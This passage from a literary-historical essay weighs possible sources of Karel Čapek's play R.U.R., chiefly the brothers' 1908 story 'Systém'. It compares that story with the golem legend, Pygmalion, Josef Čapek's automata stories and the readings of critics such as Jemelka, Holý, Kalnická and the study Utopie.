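Taken literally, the anecdote suggests that a story written twelve years before the play had little influence on it. But Karel Čapek was writing a comic scene, long after the event, to credit his brother with one word. A sudden idea may also draw on something the writer has half forgotten. More strikingly, neither brother in the anecdote mentions the resemblance to "Systém", which they had reprinted only two years before the play. This is slight evidence against a conscious return to the story, though Čapek had no particular need to mention it in a column about a word.

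In the centenary volume, Petr Jemelka writes that the word "robot" was invented in Trenčianske Teplice, a Slovak spa where the brothers' father was working as a doctor, but the column doesn't mention a place. The introduction to a reprint of the column, Čapek and Čapek's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), describes the word as Josef's only credited contribution to the text of *R.U.R.*, although he also designed the cover of the first edition, which names him as an editor. If Karel did draw on "Systém", which the brothers wrote together, Josef's contribution to the play went beyond the word.

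### "Robot" and "automat"

Zunt reports that the Brothers Čapek Society in Prague considers it a mistake to believe, as some people do, that Josef had already used "robot" in "Opilec" ("The Drunkard"), a story in his 1917 collection *Lelio*. The word in the story is *automat*, and Zunt put a scan of a 1925 edition online as proof. That edition can't show directly what Josef printed in 1917, but "robot" was famous by then, so anyone revising the story for it would have been more likely to add the word than to remove it.

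The mistake is easy to understand, because "Opilec" does feature an artificial man. Jemelka, who dates the story to 1915, describes it as being about an attempt to build a mechanical double that can compare people's faces with a photograph. The double is supposed to find and follow a chosen person, but it does not work reliably. Jemelka also mentions "L'éventail" ("The Fan"), a story the brothers wrote together about a female automaton that alternately says "si" and "no", and *Umělý člověk* (*The Artificial Man*, 1924), in which Josef made fun of standardised modern life and, briefly, of *R.U.R.*

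Jemelka uses these works to show that the brothers were interested in artificial people before Karel wrote the play. He leaves out "Systém", which does not belong in a list of artificial people. Anyone who looks for earlier Robots only among automata will therefore miss the story, even though an automaton that says "si" and "no" has little to do with the play's themes of labour and revolt.

### Chemistry and the golem

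By the 1930s most people imagined robots as metal machines, to Čapek's annoyance. He protested in a June 1935 column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, which *Science Fiction Studies* published in English in 1996. He had read about a new Moscow film in which mechanical robots driven by electromagnetic waves trample the world. The film was evidently *Gibel sensatsii* (*Loss of Sensation*), which Jemelka describes as a Soviet adaptation of *R.U.R.*

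Čapek insisted that his own Robots did not contain a single cogwheel. He had been thinking of science rather than technology, especially the work of chemists, who were then discovering enzymes, hormones and vitamins. But he had too much respect for life to let Rossum make a living cell in a test tube. Rossum instead finds a different organic substance that behaves like living matter and could have become the basis of life if evolution had taken another path. The Robots become fully alive only when they acquire souls, and Čapek admitted that this happens with "considerable inaccuracy and mysticism". According to Jemelka, the biologist B. Němec noticed a strain of vitalism in the play, the belief that chemistry alone cannot explain life.

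In this column Čapek was mainly explaining what the Robots are made of. "Systém" has no bearing on that question, so his not mentioning it proves very little. But at the end Čapek says that he had wanted his rebellious Robots to protest against "the mechanical superstition of our times", which Ripraton already holds in a very pure form in "Systém".

Another statement from 1935, in which Čapek calls the play a modern version of the golem legend, has had more influence on critics. Holý quotes the sentence, and Ambros, who studies adaptations of golem stories and of *R.U.R.*, gives its source as the German-language newspaper *Prager Tagblatt*. In the best-known form of this Jewish legend, Rabbi Löw of Prague shapes a man from clay and brings him to life with a magical combination of letters. The golem has no mind of his own. He follows orders and protects the ghetto until he flies into a rage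 and smashes everything around him, and the rabbi has to destroy him. Holý points out that the legend came from Galicia and that storytellers moved it to Prague only in the nineteenth century. By 1920 the writers Alois Jirásek and Gustav Meyrink had used it, and Henrik Galeen and Paul Wegener had made films of it.

Čapek also said in 1935, as Jemelka notes, that the golem had not been his starting point and that he had noticed the connection only after finishing the play. The sentence that Holý quotes therefore describes a resemblance Čapek saw afterwards, though Holý presents the golem as a possible inspiration. The German study *Zur Medialisierung des Körpers im Werk des Karel Capek* also begins its analysis of the play with the legend and its transformation. If Čapek could write the play without thinking of a legend that every Prague author knew, he could also have overlooked a short newspaper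 joke from his youth.

The golem legend accounts for little beyond the obedient servant who turns on his maker. There is only one golem, and he is not made to save on wages. *Utopie* points out that romantic fiction usually has a single strange being, such as a golem or a living statue, whereas the Čapeks' utopias have a whole nation of them. Jemelka likewise credits Karel with moving from the individual horror story to the fate of a civilisation. The brothers had already written about a group of rebels in "Systém", in the same year that Arthur Holitscher wrote his play *Der Golem*.

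### Worker-machines and puppets

*Utopie* takes "Systém" more seriously than Čapek's explanations suggest. It connects the story with the play through the inventors and businessmen described earlier and through a third type of character, which it labels X, like the unknown in an equation. This type is a reduced or inhuman being whom the other two create or exploit. Examples include Ripraton's workers, the Robots, the newts of *Válka s Mloky*, the insects of *Ze života hmyzu* and the heroine of *Věc Makropulos* (*The Makropulos Affair*, 1922), a singer who has lived for three centuries and no longer cares about anything.

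*Utopie* argues that the Čapeks reversed the traditional utopia, in which the inhabitants stay the same and the visitor learns from them. Their inventors and businessmen hardly change, while the reduced beings become more human, and this change sets off the catastrophe. Eventually a leader emerges from the crowd. This is Damon in *R.U.R.*, Chief Salamander in the novel about the newts, and Bob Gibbon, a worker also known as No. C 10 707, in "Systém". The rebels thus produce a ruler of their own and repeat, in distorted form, the society they are attacking.

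Bob Gibbon's number is small but useful evidence of a link between the story and the play. Ripraton numbers his workers in the 1908 story, and the Robots wear brass numbers on their chests. However, numbered people are common in fiction about regimented societies, so Čapek could have thought of the brass plates without remembering Gibbon.

The chapter's main claim about the two works is that the Robots heighten the metaphor of a worker turned into a machine. In the story, an employer tries to turn living people into machines, while in the play a manufacturer starts from the idea of the worker as a machine and builds one. *Utopie* distinguishes the two by calling Ripraton's worker a human machine and the Robot a machine in human form. Its statement that both become "humanised" is less precise, since Ripraton's workers were already human.

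*Utopie* finds a second source for the Robots in the puppet-like figures of the brothers' early work, most of them women. They appear in "L'éventail", in "Povídka poučná" ("An Instructive Tale"), in "Ex centro" and in the comedy *Lásky hra osudná* (*The Fateful Game of Love*), which imitates the fixed types of the commedia dell'arte. These figures remind the audience that the fictional world is artificial, and the confusion of people with puppets is a game about illusion and reality. In "Systém" a similar confusion becomes a moral and political matter, because people treated as machines revolt. In *R.U.R.*, the comedy of Helena mistaking Robots for people and then people for Robots is close to the puppet pieces, while the uprising is closer to "Systém".

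This account explains why a play about the end of humankind begins so lightly, which the golem legend does not. But *Utopie* gets the chronology wrong. It dates "Systém" to about the same time as the puppet pieces and describes it as if it took their theme a step further. *Lásky hra osudná* dates from 1911, and "L'éventail" belongs to a collection of stories written between 1910 and 1912. "Systém", from 1908, is at least two years older than either. The brothers' interest in mechanised people therefore began with Ripraton's factory workers, before the puppet pieces.

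Type X is also too broad to show that one particular work grew out of another, since it includes both an immortal singer and a factory workforce. *Utopie* makes a good case that the story and the play reflect the same way of thinking, but it offers no letter, draft or recollection showing that Karel had "Systém" in mind in 1920.

Critics can also reach the same interpretation of the Robots without the story. The literary-historical chapter *Karel Čapek* interprets the Robot as a human being reduced to what is useful and exchangeable. Love, passion and sadness seem superfluous, yet they allow life to begin again at the end. The chapter calls *R.U.R.* Čapek's first truly post-war work and stresses the shock of the war, although it also finds that an earlier crisis of mechanical materialism had prepared the ground. Its discussion of the play does not mention "Systém", which would have been good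 evidence that the theme was older than the war.

### Women and the sea

Jan Schneider's 2000 essay on the story appeared in a volume in honour of the literary theorist Květoslav Chvatík. Kalnická, in *Čapkové a metafora ženy*, takes up his discussion of the title and interprets the story entirely through its symbols. She does not mention *R.U.R.*

Kalnická regards the religious party on the boat, with its closed space and firm beliefs, as a second system like Ripraton's. In her view, the sea and women stand for everything fluid and uncontrollable, which threatens both systems and which the brothers welcome. She compares the women's accidental entry into the factory to Freud's return of the repressed. She does not think the brothers rejected order altogether, because the believers hand out lifebelts and the swimmers go back to dry land.

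Kalnická's essay makes sense of the comic voyage, which *Utopie* mentions only in brackets. It also applies a lot of philosophy to only a few pages of comedy, including Nietzsche's Dionysian principle and William James's idea of consciousness as a stream. She does not claim that the brothers were following James, and 1908 would have been early for that. Karel started his philosophy degree in 1909 and published his book on pragmatism, James's school, in 1918. Kalnická misdates the story to 1918, which makes the parallel with James look closer than it is.

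Kalnická also discusses Karel's later essays on people, in one of which he expects women to correct the one-sided professional interests of "limited and stubborn specialists". Six such specialists run the factory in *R.U.R.*, so she could easily have extended her interpretation to Helena. Holý gives this reading some support when he counts Helena, with Alquist and the nurse Nana, among those who oppose the managers' dangerous illusions.

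The parallel is only partial, because Helena does not stay outside the system. *Utopie* traces how she becomes part of what she came to change. As a childless woman she even comes to resemble the Robots, and a Robot with her name takes her place at the end. The writer Marie Majerová raised a different objection in her February 1921 review of the play. In the passage Holý quotes, she complains that the men pamper Helena, hide the real situation from her and ignore what goes on in her mind. "Systém" is open to a similar complaint. Its women matter only through their effect on the workers, and Kalnická, who sees them as a life-giving force, accepts a friendlier version of the men's view.

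### Pygmalion, Edison's woman and the newts

Holý, writing for students, does not mention "Systém" but adds the Greek myth of Pygmalion to the list of possible sources. In the myth, a sculptor falls in love with his statue of a woman and marries her after the goddess Aphrodite brings her to life. Holý sees a parallel in Dr Gall, whose love for Helena leads him to make the Robots more human, and in the two Robots who fall in love. The myth therefore helps explain the play's ending, which the golem legend does little to explain, but Pygmalion wants a wife, not a worker. Holý looks for sources of the catastrophe in plays of the time, Kaiser's *Gas* and Karl Kraus's *The Last Days of Mankind*, a play about the war whose key scenes Kraus had published in his magazine between 1915 and 1917.

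Jemelka proposes a more recent artificial woman, the android created by the inventor Edison in Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel *L'Ève future*. The novel came out in Czech in 1920, the year of the play, but Jemelka offers it only as a possibility. Most readers connect the name Domin with the Latin *dominus*, "master". Čapek may have been mocking the botanist Karel Domin, who had helped to block a professorship for the philosopher Emanuel Rádl in 1916, though Jemelka calls this a mere hypothesis that would be difficult to verify.

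Interest in artificial life has also shaped the play's most recent English edition, *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life*, with a new translation by Štěpán Šimek. In *Prove You're Not a Robot*, Bolton (2024) uses the edition as an occasion to revisit the origins of the word "robot" and praise the play's foresight. This focus on artificial life follows Čapek's own remarks about chemistry, and it naturally draws attention away from "Systém", which has no laboratory.

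Yet Holý's explanation of what the Robots mean comes very close to "Systém". He thinks they may be a caricature of the mechanised mass person produced by industrial society, or the product of an inhuman capitalist system that ignores the soul in pursuit of profit. He also allows for a political reading, in which they embody revolutionary terror. He compares the Robots with the newts in Čapek's 1936 novel to show that Čapek was writing about people. The newts take over everything practical from human civilisation and leave out whatever is playful, fantastic or old. In "Systém", Ripraton tries to leave out much the same things.
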